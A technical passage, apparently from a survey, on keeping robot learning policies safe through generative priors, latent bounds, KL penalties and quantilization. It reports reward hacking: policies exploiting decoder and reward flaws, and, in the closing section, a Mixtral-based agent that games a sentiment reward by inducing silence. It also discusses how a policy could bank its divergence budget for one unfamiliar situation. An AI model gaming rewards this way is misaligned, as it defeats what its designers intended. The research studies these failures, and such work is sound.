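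The general model still failed sometimes until it ran 10 episodes on the robot by itself, with the specialist supplying better actions for the states it reached. It then succeeded in all 30 trials. On a table-clearing task, training on 50 recorded specialist episodes gave 90% success, while 10 recorded episodes plus 10 of the model's own gave 100%. The model's mistakes led it into states that successful recordings rarely contain, so it needed examples of how to recover.

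Examples of recovery don't always help. Whenever Kripner and Straka's simulated robot was about to fail, a scripted expert took over, picked up or placed the chess piece correctly, and handed back control. Training on about 1,000 of these corrected episodes gave no consistent improvement.

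## Letting the policy choose only among actions the generative model can produce

A policy that copies recordings stops improving once the copy is finished. To keep it learning, a designer can place the generative model between the policy and the motors. The policy then outputs a latent variable $z$, and a frozen decoder $f$, trained beforehand on recorded behaviour, turns $z$ into an action:

$$z \sim \pi(z \mid s), \qquad a = f(z; s).$$

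Wagenmaker and colleagues treat this as a new decision problem in which the latent variables are the actions:

$$P'(s' \mid s, z) = P\bigl(s' \mid s, f(z;s)\bigr), \qquad r'(s,z) = r\bigl(s, f(z;s)\bigr).$$

Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the new problem without changes to account for the decoder. The decoder also shapes the random actions a policy tries early in training. Random joint commands would jerk a feeding robot's spoon about, but the decoder turns random latent variables into ordinary approaches to the mouth.

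### Why the latent variable needs a bound

During training, the decoder's inputs roughly follow a standard Gaussian. In each dimension, about 95% of values lie between −2 and 2, and only about one in 16,000 lies beyond ±4. If the policy outputs $z = 10$, the decoder receives an input unlike any in its training, and the resulting action is unpredictable. Designers therefore limit each component of the policy's output to a range $(-\eta, \eta)$, usually with a tanh function. A small $\eta$ keeps the policy close to the most typical behaviour, while a larger one lets it search a wider range of actions for higher reward.

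Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that because a normalising flow is invertible, a policy that chooses its input $z$ loses no freedom over actions. This is a drawback for safety. Every possible action, however dangerous, is produced by some value of $z$, so only the bound on $z$ restricts what the policy can do.

### PLAS, PARROT and GenRL

PLAS (Zhou, Bajracharya and Held, 2021) uses a CVAE in this way for offline learning, to keep the policy from choosing actions missing from the data. PARROT (Singh et al., 2021) trains a normalising flow on successful episodes, and a new policy then learns further tasks online by acting through the flow. Neither method has a cost function separate from the reward.

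*Training and Evaluation of Deep Policies Using Reinforcement Learning and Generative Models* (Ghadirzadeh, Poklukar and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to whole motions. In its method, GenRL, the policy chooses a latent variable of two, three or six numbers once per hockey shot, and the generative model decodes it into 69 consecutive commands for the robot arm's seven joints. The researchers guided the arm by hand through a few shots, then randomly varied the joint velocities to produce 40,000 example motions.

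The policy then learned to shoot a puck at targets by trial and error in simulation. The hockey blade never hit the table during this training. It hit the table for many time steps under PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard online algorithm, even though both started from the same amount of recorded data.

GenRL's decoder does not receive the state. It works like a library of motions that avoid hitting the table, which is enough when the table stays still. But a person being fed can turn their head, and the policy cannot correct a motion once it has begun.

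### Why safe data can make unsafe actions likely

A decoder trained only on safe recordings can still assign high likelihood to unsafe actions. In *SAFER*, Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) trained PARROT on safe, successful episodes of a grasping task and found that it gave high likelihood to many unsafe actions it had not seen. They cite earlier work showing that deep generative models can give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than their own training data.

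For example, suppose that 10 millimetres is the longest safe movement towards a person's mouth, and that the recorded safe movements are spread evenly between 0 and 10 millimetres. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 5 and standard deviation 2.9. It gives movements longer than 10 millimetres a 4% probability, and an unsafe movement of 11 millimetres about half the density of a safe movement of 0. A more flexible model could fit the edge more closely, but safe data alone is not enough to tell whether longer movements are harmful or simply missing from the recordings.

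Adding the unsafe actions to the training data doesn't solve this, because ordinary training makes the model more likely to produce every action in the data. When Slack and colleagues trained PARROT on both safe and unsafe actions from successful episodes, violations rose and success fell.

### SAFER's contrastive objective

SAFER trains its flow on labelled safe and unsafe actions, and treats them differently. It begins with a limit on the probability that an unsafe action's density exceeds a threshold $h$. This probability is hard to optimise, so Slack and colleagues apply Markov's inequality:

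$$\mathbb{P}_c\bigl(p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s,c) > h\bigr) \ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s,c)\bigr]}{h}.$$

Penalising the right-hand side therefore also limits the left. For numerical stability, they then replace the density in the penalty with its logarithm, which gives the objective that training maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\bigl[\log p(a \mid s,c) - \lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s,c)\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(c \mid \Lambda)\,\|\,p(c)\bigr).$$

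The first term raises the likelihood of safe actions, and the second lowers the likelihood of unsafe ones. Slack and colleagues call the result a lower bound on their original objective, but switching to logarithms breaks the inequality, since $\log p$ is always smaller than $p$. The new penalty also has no lower limit, so a model can keep improving the objective by pushing the density of an unsafe action towards zero. The researchers therefore clip the gradients and freeze the term if it starts to diverge. They tried only very small weights $\lambda$, 0.0001 and 0.00001.

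The *safety variable* $c$ describes the current surroundings. A network infers it from $\Lambda$, the 16 most recent camera images, which may show an obstacle hidden in the current one. The KL term keeps the inferred variable close to a fixed prior distribution.

The safety variable and the contrastive term work only together. Without the variable, success never exceeded 10% on the two tasks Slack and colleagues tried. With the variable but without the contrastive term, the method caused more violations than plain PARROT on five of six tasks.

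### SAFER's latent bound

Slack and colleagues also argue that some bound $\eta$ makes every action safe, in every state, for any policy trained through the decoder. They make two assumptions:

- Every state has at least one safe action.
- Training has succeeded so well that every safe action is much more likely than every unsafe one.

Their proof is a sketch. They conclude that the likely, safe actions lie near zero and the unsafe ones further out, because latent variables near zero have the highest density under the Gaussian.

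This leaves out the determinant in the flow's density formula, which corrects for stretching. In the drinking-straw example, half of the recorded movements passed on each side of the straw. A one-dimensional flow that fits this data must send $z = 0$ to the midpoint, where the movement hits the straw. The flow stretches the space around $z = 0$ so much that this collision still has almost no density. Both assumptions can therefore hold even though every range of $z$ around zero contains a collision.

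Slack and colleagues set the bound from data. They start with a wide range, run the flow backwards to find the latent variable of each recorded action, and narrow the range until the desired share of the actions inside it is safe. Their experiments allow up to 15% unsafe actions. On one task, tighter bounds reduced violations but stopped the robot from succeeding.

They tested several bounds by drawing random actions from the decoder, and judged that the share of unsafe actions matched the intended limits well. But a trained policy chooses actions for their reward, so if the unsafe 15% earned more, the policy could choose from them at every step.

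### Results on six grasping tasks

Slack and colleagues based their tasks on the board game Operation. A simulated arm must lift an object out of a container, and touching the container counts as a violation. A scripted policy with added noise supplied a million steps of labelled data. The researchers then trained a new policy online for 50,000 steps on each of six harder tasks, rewarding only success. It received no violation signal, so the decoder was its only source of information about safety. The table compares SAFER with PARROT and with SAC, which had no prior.

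| Task | SAC success | PARROT success | SAFER success | SAC violations | PARROT violations | SAFER violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 21% | 2,045 | 6,332 | 610 |
| 2 | 0% | 13% | 87% | 876 | 307 | 51 |
| 3 | 0% | 26% | 89% | 1,055 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 0% | 16% | 28% | 2,736 | 541 | 455 |
| 5 | 0% | 34% | 54% | 2,188 | 2,414 | 1,707 |
| 6 | 2% | 6% | 83% | 756 | 932 | 7 |

On task 1, PARROT caused three times as many violations as SAC, which learns without a prior. This is probably because PARROT's actions take the arm to the container, where it can do damage, while an untrained SAC policy often moves it elsewhere. Over all six tasks, PARROT caused 10,539 violations, SAC 9,656 and SAFER 2,840. PARROT's prior, trained only on safe behaviour, therefore did not reduce violations overall, although it helped greatly on tasks 2, 3 and 4.

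SAFER's safety advantage over PARROT varies by task. The two are nearly equally safe on task 3, and the difference on task 4 is much smaller than the variation between runs. SAFER succeeded more often on every task. It uses the unsafe labels both in the objective and to set the bound, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two uses.

Another baseline took 90% of its actions at random from SAFER's decoder and the rest from an ordinary SAC policy. It caused about 23,100 violations over the six tasks, more than SAC alone. On task 1 it caused 6,203 violations. Only about 5,000 steps used SAC, so at least 1,200 of these violations occurred on steps that used the decoder. This suggests that SAFER's low violation counts depend partly on the policy learning which latent variables to choose.

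SAFER still trains its policy online, so its 2,840 violations are contacts the robot made while learning. In a care task, some could be contacts with a person. The method also needs examples of unsafe behaviour, which Slack and colleagues list as a limitation. A simulator can supply examples involving a container, but realistic examples of a robot hurting someone are much harder to obtain.

### LSPC: safe actions first, reward second

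*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a two-stage method called latent safety-prioritized constraints (LSPC). Both stages use only recorded data, so LSPC needs no new environment steps.

**Learning safe actions.** LSPC trains a CVAE on all the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that lead to less cost:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal D}\Bigl[e^{\lambda\,(V_c(s) - Q_c(s,a))}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CVAE}}(s,a)\Bigr].$$

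$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CVAE}}$ is the usual CVAE objective. $Q_c(s,a)$ is the learned estimate of future cost after action $a$, and $V_c(s)$ is the corresponding estimate for the state. With $\lambda = 2$, as in the main experiments, an action whose estimated cost is 1 below the state's has weight 7.4, and an action 1 above it has weight 0.14. Sampling the latent variable from a small range then gives a cautious policy called LSPC-S.

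**Seeking reward.** LSPC then freezes the decoder and trains a second network, $\mu(z \mid s)$, to choose latent variables that decode into the more rewarding recorded actions:

$$\max_\mu\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal D,\ z \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s)}\Bigl[e^{\zeta\,(Q_r(s,a) - V_r(s))}\,\log p(a \mid s,z)\Bigr], \qquad z \in (-\eta, \eta).$$

$Q_r$ and $V_r$ are the matching estimates for reward, and $\zeta$ sets how strongly the best actions dominate. The resulting policy, LSPC-O, had an average cost below the limit in all three families of the DSRL benchmark.

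SAFER lowers the likelihood of unsafe actions, while LSPC mostly copies them less. LSPC's exponential weights are never zero, so it still copies costly actions to some extent. On the driving tasks, however, LSPC sets the weight to zero for any action whose estimated cost is above 0.02.

The order of the stages matters. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that the decoder learned rewarding actions and the second network was trained to reduce cost, a tight bound left the network too little room to make the policy safe. A looser bound reduced the cost but also the reward. The network can choose only among the behaviours that the decoder has learned, so the decoder needs to learn the safe ones.

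### What LSPC guarantees

LSPC has a theorem that limits how far the expected cost can exceed the allowed value $\kappa$:

$$V_c^{\pi} \ \le\ \kappa + \sqrt{2}\,C_m\,\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$C_m$ is the highest cost of a single step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. The theorem assumes that the final policy is within $\varepsilon_1$ nats of the safe CVAE policy, and that the CVAE policy is within $\varepsilon_2$ nats of the best policy that meets the cost limit.

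With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the experiments, and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. If both distances are 0.01 nats, the theorem's bound on the excess cost is 2,828. The bound rules nothing out until the distances fall to around 0.00001 nats. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon_2$, because the best policy is unknown.

According to another theorem, the excess shrinks toward zero roughly as the inverse fourth root of the dataset's size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The proof assumes that an error weighted by how often the best policy visits each state cannot be larger than the average error over the recorded states, which is not true in general. Suppose the recordings are split equally between two states, and the best policy visits only the first. If the learned policy is completely wrong in the first state and right in the second, its error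 is 1 when weighted by the best policy's visits but 0.5 when averaged over the recordings. The assumption therefore leaves out the main difficulty of offline learning, which is that the recordings may rarely cover the states the best policy visits. The evidence for LSPC's safety comes from its test results rather than its theorems.

The value of $\eta$ also has to be chosen by testing. LSPC uses 0.25 on most tasks and 0.6 on most of the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, and a wider range brings more reward and more cost. The researchers call this choice a key limitation because no theory connects $\eta$ to the resulting cost.

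Limiting each latent coordinate to ±0.25 also keeps the policy far from typical Gaussian samples. LSPC's latent variable has 32 dimensions, and Gaussian samples in 32 dimensions usually lie about 5.7 from the centre, while no point in LSPC's range is more than 1.4 away. Almost no samples fall that close to the centre, even though the density is highest there, so the decoder has had little training in that region if it uses all 32 dimensions. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) uses a spherical latent space instead, which better matches where Gaussian samples lie.

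### Steering a diffusion policy through its noise

When a diffusion policy's starting noise $w$ fixes its action, the noise can serve as the latent variable, as in Wagenmaker and colleagues' diffusion steering. Recorded data contain actions but not the noise that would produce them, so the method trains two critics:

1. An action critic learns the value of actions from the recorded transitions.
2. A noise critic draws random noise, decodes it with the frozen diffusion policy, and learns to predict the action critic's score for the result.
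3. The noise policy learns to choose noise that the noise critic scores highly.

This also reduces the experience needed, because different noise vectors often decode to nearly the same action, and a score for that action then applies to all of those vectors.

In tests on ten simulated movement and manipulation tasks, scored on success rather than safety, the offline version raised the success rate from 3% to 93% on a task with a single cube and from 0% to 88% on one with several kinds of objects. The rate stayed at 0% on two others, a giant maze and a button puzzle.

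Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that the offline version is naturally conservative because any noise decodes to an action like those in the data. But they note that the decoder matches the demonstrations only when the noise follows the Gaussian it was trained on. In *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, Simsir and Oguz (2026) tested online steering on the HalfCheetah running task with noise vectors of length up to 100, which would be typical of Gaussian noise only in 10,000 dimensions. The steering policy drifted towards larger and larger noise, and its performance fell. This is probably because the noise critic learns only from Gaussian noise, so its scores for much larger noise are unreliable, and the policy moves towards noise that the critic overrates.

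Simsir and Oguz's method adds a learned shift to ordinary random noise and limits the shift's average size:

$$w = \epsilon + \Delta(s,\epsilon), \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta(s,\epsilon)\|^2 \le \delta .$$

A multiplier enforces this limit, as it does the cost limit in a CMDP. Without the multiplier, training a simulated hand to turn a pen became unstable. The limit can also preserve variety. In a test with four equally good goals, limits of 0.01 and 0.05 kept several goals in use, while a limit of 0.1 left only one. Ordinary diffusion steering settled on one goal immediately.

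Simsir and Oguz trained the shift in simulation and tested it on a real arm. Successes rose from 18 to 33 in 40 trials of moving a cube, and from 11 to 17 in 20 trials of hanging up a mug. They did not measure safety violations. Their limit is an average over steps, so with $\delta = 0.35$, the value in most of their experiments, the policy could leave the noise unchanged for 99 steps and shift it by almost 6 units on the hundredth. A strict bound at every step would be safer for an arm near someone's face.

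Other recent methods differ in what they optimise and when:

- *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) trains the latent policy online with PPO and adds a penalty that keeps it near the decoder's reliable region.
- *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026) optimises the noise while the robot runs. Its generative policy decodes in one step, which makes repeated optimisation fast enough.
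- Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the diffusion policy itself on recorded data. Their policy can change more freely, but no frozen decoder limits its actions.

*Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) applies Wagenmaker and colleagues' noise-steering method to a robot that navigates among people. The steering policy also learns online here, so it tries new choices in the environment as it adapts.

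### Unsafe actions between safe ones, and safe actions that are missing

Random sampling from a good decoder would rarely produce the collision with the straw, but a policy trained to maximize reward might find it, because the straight path through the straw is the shortest. Something similar seems to have happened in LSPC's experiments, where LSPC-O sometimes had much higher costs than LSPC-S with the same decoder. The LSPC paper attributes this partly to the reward-maximizing network exploiting errors in the decoder.

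Designers can look for such errors before the robot moves. Ghadirzadeh and colleagues draw a sphere around each recorded motion, reaching to its third-nearest neighbour, and measure *precision*, the share of generated motions that fall inside at least one sphere. *Recall*, calculated the same way, is the share of recorded motions that the model can reproduce. Across their 18 models, recall correlated strongly with the final policy's reward, at 0.74 for hockey and 0.91 for a basketball task, while precision did not correlate significantly. Designers who choose the decoder that earns the most reward would therefore favour wide coverage and could overlook the stray motions that matter for safety.

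A bound on $z$ limits how unusual the chosen action can be, but it doesn't protect against unfamiliar states. If the person slumps into a position that no recording contains, even $z=0$ can decode to a bad movement.

The decoder can also make a necessary action impossible. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that steering works as long as the original policy sometimes solves the task, so it cannot add a missing skill, even if safety requires that skill. Suppose the person starts to choke, but every recorded meal went smoothly. The decoder may then be unable to produce a fast retreat from any latent variable within the bound, and more training in the latent space will not change that. The designer would have to record retreats or let a separate controller bypass the decoder.

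## Penalising or capping departure from the model of safe behaviour

A penalty is less rigid than a frozen decoder. The policy commands the joints directly, and training subtracts a penalty from the reward for actions that are unlikely under a behaviour prior. The policy can still learn to retreat quickly from a choking person if the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty, but it can learn a harmful movement in the same way.

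### The best policy under a KL penalty

Designers usually measure the departure by the KL divergence from the policy $\pi$ to the prior $\pi_0$. For a single decision, training then maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the action and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Add a multiplier $\nu$ to make the probabilities sum to 1, differentiate with respect to $\pi(a \mid s)$ and set the result to zero:

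$$Q(s,a) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} + 1\right) + \nu = 0 .$$

Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} \pi_0(a' \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a')/\beta}} .$$

The best policy therefore gives each action a probability proportional to its probability under the prior times the exponential of its value divided by the penalty weight. Suppose a feeding arm can approach slowly (value 1), approach quickly (value 2) or jab with the spoon (value 10, because of a flaw in the reward).

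| | Slow approach | Quick approach | Jab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 70% | 29.99% | 0.01% |
| Best policy, $\beta = 5$ | 65.6% | 34.3% | 0.06% |
| Best policy, $\beta = 2$ | 58.2% | 41.1% | 0.7% |
| Best policy, $\beta = 1$ | 30.1% | 35.1% | 34.8% |

Lowering the penalty weight from 2 to 1 makes the jab almost fifty times as likely and the quick approach slightly less likely. A designer who watched only the ordinary movements could miss the increase in jabs.

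If the prior gives the jab a probability of exactly zero, the policy never chooses it, however high its value, because zero times any exponential is zero. In the original objective, the penalty for using it would be infinite. But neural priors almost never assign zero probability, since a Gaussian has some density everywhere, as does a normalising flow with a Gaussian input. A movement ten standard deviations from a Gaussian's centre has $e^{-50}$ times the density at the centre, and a value advantage of $50\beta$ offsets that difference. The prior can also be wrong about which actions are rare, as when PARROT's flow gave high likelihood to unsafe grasps that were absent from its training data.

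In a task with many steps the same formula applies, but $Q$ must include future rewards minus future penalties. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves that alternating between estimating these values and improving the policy converges if the number of actions is finite and the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ is defined almost everywhere. A trained network will fall short of the optimal policy, and *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) shows that the penalised value it loses equals $\beta$ times its KL divergence from that policy, summed over the steps of the episode.

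The type of prior also affects what the penalty discourages. If the policy and the prior are both Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the divergence is simply

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{\|\mu_\pi - \mu_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ are their means. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses this kind of relation to turn a KL cap in every state into a limit on the distance between the robot's mean action and a human's. In the drinking-straw example, however, the Gaussian prior has its mean at the straw, so moving the policy's mean to either safe path costs 0.5 nats while aiming at the straw costs nothing. A prior that represents both paths would charge $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats for always going left, and far more for a collision.

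### What a budget for the whole episode guarantees

A designer can set a fixed budget for the divergence instead of a price. Suppose the prior violates safety in $p = 0.01\%$ of episodes when it controls the robot itself, and the policy may depart from it by 1 nat over a whole episode. Call the policy's violation rate $q$. Sorting the episodes into safe and unsafe discards information, and this can never increase a KL divergence, so

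$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \ \le\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \ \le\ 1 .$$

With $p = 0.0001$, the left-hand side reaches 1 at $q \approx 0.155$, so the budget permits violations in 15.5% of episodes, about 1,550 times the prior's rate. A policy can reach this limit by making every unsafe episode 1,550 times as likely and every safe one slightly less likely. Each unsafe episode then has a log-ratio of $\ln 1{,}550 \approx 7.35$, but KL divergence averages the log-ratio over the policy's episodes, and only 15.5% of them are unsafe.

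A cap on each episode is much stronger. If no episode $\tau$ may become more than $e$ times as likely as under the prior, then

$$q = \sum_{\tau\ \text{unsafe}} \pi(\tau) \ \le\ e\sum_{\tau\ \text{unsafe}} \pi_0(\tau) = e\,p \approx 0.027\% .$$

Both limits are 1 nat, but one applies to the average over episodes and the other to every episode. The table compares them for other budgets with the same prior.

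| Budget $B$ | Highest violation rate if the average is at most $B$ nats | Highest violation rate if no episode is more than $e^B$ times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.38% | 0.0101% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 0.027% |
| 5 | 61.5% | 1.5% |

At 9.2 nats, the logarithm of 10,000, either limit lets every episode be unsafe.

These are worst cases, in which unsafe episodes earn more reward. If violations are unrelated to reward, maximising reward does not favour using the allowed departure from the prior to make them more likely. The guarantees also depend on having the correct value of $p$, the prior's violation rate when it runs the robot, which can differ from the rate in the recordings. Showing with 95% confidence that $p$ is no higher than 0.01% would take about 30,000 test meals without a violation.

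A per-step divergence budget can look stricter than it is, because an episode's divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at its steps. A budget of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 2 nats over 200 steps, which permits violations in 28% of episodes.

A fixed penalty can also cap departure from the model of safe behaviour if the total reward is bounded. When actions have predictable results, the best penalised policy makes no episode more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the model, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight and $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible total reward. Setting $\beta$ equal to $R$ therefore caps every episode at $e$ times its probability under the model, but leaves little room for improvement.

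If the reward is unbounded, even a tiny KL divergence can let a policy exploit errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study rewards that are *heavy-tailed* under the prior, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that some policies then have arbitrarily high average reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence, without being any more useful than the prior. For example, if a sensor fault adds a million points to one meal in a million, raising the fault's frequency to one meal in 10,000 adds 99 points to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.0004 nats. The cap of $e$ per episode would limit the gain to 1.7 points.

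The problem may be less common than the theorem suggests. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for language models and found that the rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. They also point out that a bounded reward prevents the failure. They cite penalising differences in the states a policy visits as an alternative to comparing actions, but this does not remove the weakness they prove.

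### Quantilization

Quantilization is a simple way to implement the stronger cap. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed it in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted distribution by estimated value, then picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, weighted by their original probabilities. An action here can be the plan for a whole episode. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof that each action becomes at most $1/q$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Choosing from the top $1/e$ of plans (about 36.8%) therefore gives exactly the cap in the calculation above.

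If no plan can become more than a fixed number of times as likely as under the trusted distribution, the expected cost rises by at most the same factor, as long as costs are never negative. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that a choice from the top 10% has at most ten times the trusted distribution's expected cost, and that quantilization is optimal among strategies with such a guarantee. A designer can approximate quantilization without calculating probabilities. If the robot samples ten plans from the trusted distribution and carries out the best one, no plan can become more than ten times as likely, since it has only ten chances to be sampled.

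Filtered imitation, which copies only the successful episodes, is closely related. When results are predictable and every starting position has the same success rate, a perfect copy multiplies the probability of each successful episode by one over the success rate. Tytarenko's feeding policy has a 33% success rate, so the factor is 3. For bed bathing, the factor is 50, so if 1% of all attempts had succeeded while hurting the person, half of the copied policy's attempts would hurt them.

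Quantilization does little to prevent harm when high-value actions also tend to be harmful. If the fastest 10% of recorded meals are all rough, a quantilizer that picks from them is rough at every meal, and its guarantee still holds. Carey also shows that the guarantee requires an upper limit on how much good the reward leaves out. Without that limit, imitation offers a better guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers, which learned by imitating the best-scoring human demonstrations, on three tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward but was judged on how far and how long it hopped. The quantilizers outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks. On the hopping task, a quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations also did substantially better than plain imitation of all of them. On the other two tasks,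 the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, and one of these was the only task that met the conditions for the theoretical guarantee.

Repeated choices weaken the cap. If a policy selects from the top 90% at each of 200 steps, the cap for the whole episode is a factor of $(1/0.9)^{200}$, which is more than a billion and gives almost no protection. The same can happen across episodes, as *Explained Simply* notes for correlated days of trading. Suppose a sore develops only if the spoon presses the same spot at ten meals in a row, and the prior presses there at 10% of meals. The prior would cause the sore once in ten billion runs of ten meals, but a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% at each meal could cause it every time.

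### The choice and direction of the divergence

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ averages over the actions of the new policy $\pi$, so it becomes infinite if $\pi$ ever takes an action that the prior $\pi_0$ never takes. The reverse order averages over the demonstrator's actions, so it can stay small even when the new policy takes actions the demonstrator never does. If a carer never jabs and the robot jabs 1% of the time, the divergence from carer to robot can be as low as $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$ nats.

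Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, use the weaker order because they have demonstrations but not the expert's action probabilities. Their method, SCOPIL, treats safe imitation as probabilistic inference. Each action has a probability of being "good" that grows with $e^{Q/\beta}$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of an action given that it was good, which is again the prior times the exponential. SCOPIL also includes the probability of satisfying the constraints. It maximises both reward and the policy's randomness, and a multiplier increases the weight on imitating the demonstrations whenever the policy departs too far from them.

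SCOPIL was tested on a tilting-board game in which a marble had to reach a hole without crossing a line or entering a circle. With 40 demonstrated games and no cost signal, it averaged 0.087 violations per game, against 1.99 for SAC trained on reward alone and 1.54 for a method that learned a cost function from the demonstrations. On a harder board with seven circles and two lines, SCOPIL averaged 1.71. So the weaker order can work in practice, but SCOPIL is not an offline method. It corrects its policy by playing, and it trained for a million environment steps during which it could violate the constraints freely.

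Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, is worse for safety. Moving 1% of the probability to a jab adds 0.01 to the distance, whether jabs occurred once in a hundred meals under the prior or never. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under a limit on this distance, the best policy increases the probability only of actions that maximise reward. If the reward is flawed, those may be the actions the limit was meant to prevent, even if the model of the trusted person is perfect.

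### Closeness to an imitator is not closeness to the person

All the guarantees so far concern departure from the prior. A designer usually wants the robot to stay close to the carers whose behaviour the prior imitates, and Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to the prior does not ensure this. Suppose no carer ever jabs, but the prior gives a jab 0.5% probability. The divergence from the carers to the prior can be only 0.005 nats, so the prior looks like an excellent imitation. A policy that copies the prior exactly has zero divergence from it, yet its divergence from the carers is infinite. Imitation learning makes the divergence from the carers to the prior small, which does not limit the policy's divergence from the carers.

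Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the recorded behaviour. It gives each program a prior weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, so shorter programs count for more, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose the person wears an oxygen mask for the first time. The programs "act like a carer" and "act like a carer until a mask appears, then do whatever maximises reward" predicted every recorded action equally well, so they cannot be told apart from the data. If the second program is $\Delta$ bits longer, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the first one's weight.

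The same addition can be made to every program, so the imitator gives at least $2^{-\Delta}$ probability to reward-maximising behaviour once the mask appears. A policy that switches to such behaviour therefore departs from the imitator by at most

$$\ln 2^{\Delta} = \Delta \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,\Delta \ \text{nats},$$

however long it continues. (The published theorem divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.) $\Delta$ covers the code needed to describe the event, the reward and a target level of reward, plus a constant for the planner. More recordings help only by using up the simple unprecedented events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows extremely slowly.

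The theorem is hard to apply to a real robot. The ideal imitator is uncomputable, and the policy must be capable enough to find a near-optimal plan in a situation nobody has seen. The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists within the budget. Whether the budget is realistic depends on $\Delta$, for which Cohen and colleagues give no number. If the addition took 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of code, the bound would be 693 nats, far above a lifetime budget of 10. But if the policy were allowed 1 nat per meal and could carry over what it didn't use, it could accumulate 693 nats in 231 days at three meals a day. It could then imitate the carers for months and save its whole allowance for one unfamiliar situation.

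The argument's first step is more plausible for ordinary networks. In an unfamiliar state, a well-calibrated predictor should be uncertain about what the carer would do, and reinforcement learning can exploit that uncertainty.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in a language model, Mixtral. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, while unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the prior. The agent earned more reward when a separate model rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time.

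The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and penalties large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. So they built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. They used most of their divergence budget early to establish a pattern of mutual silence, which Mixtral then continued with little further divergence. The agent with a 20-nat budget also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and preferred the unmodified teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

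Doubling the length of the conversation did not make the silence rarer with a total divergence budget of 10 nats, and made it more frequent with 20 nats, even though the divergence per token had halved. This supports setting budgets for whole episodes rather than for each token.

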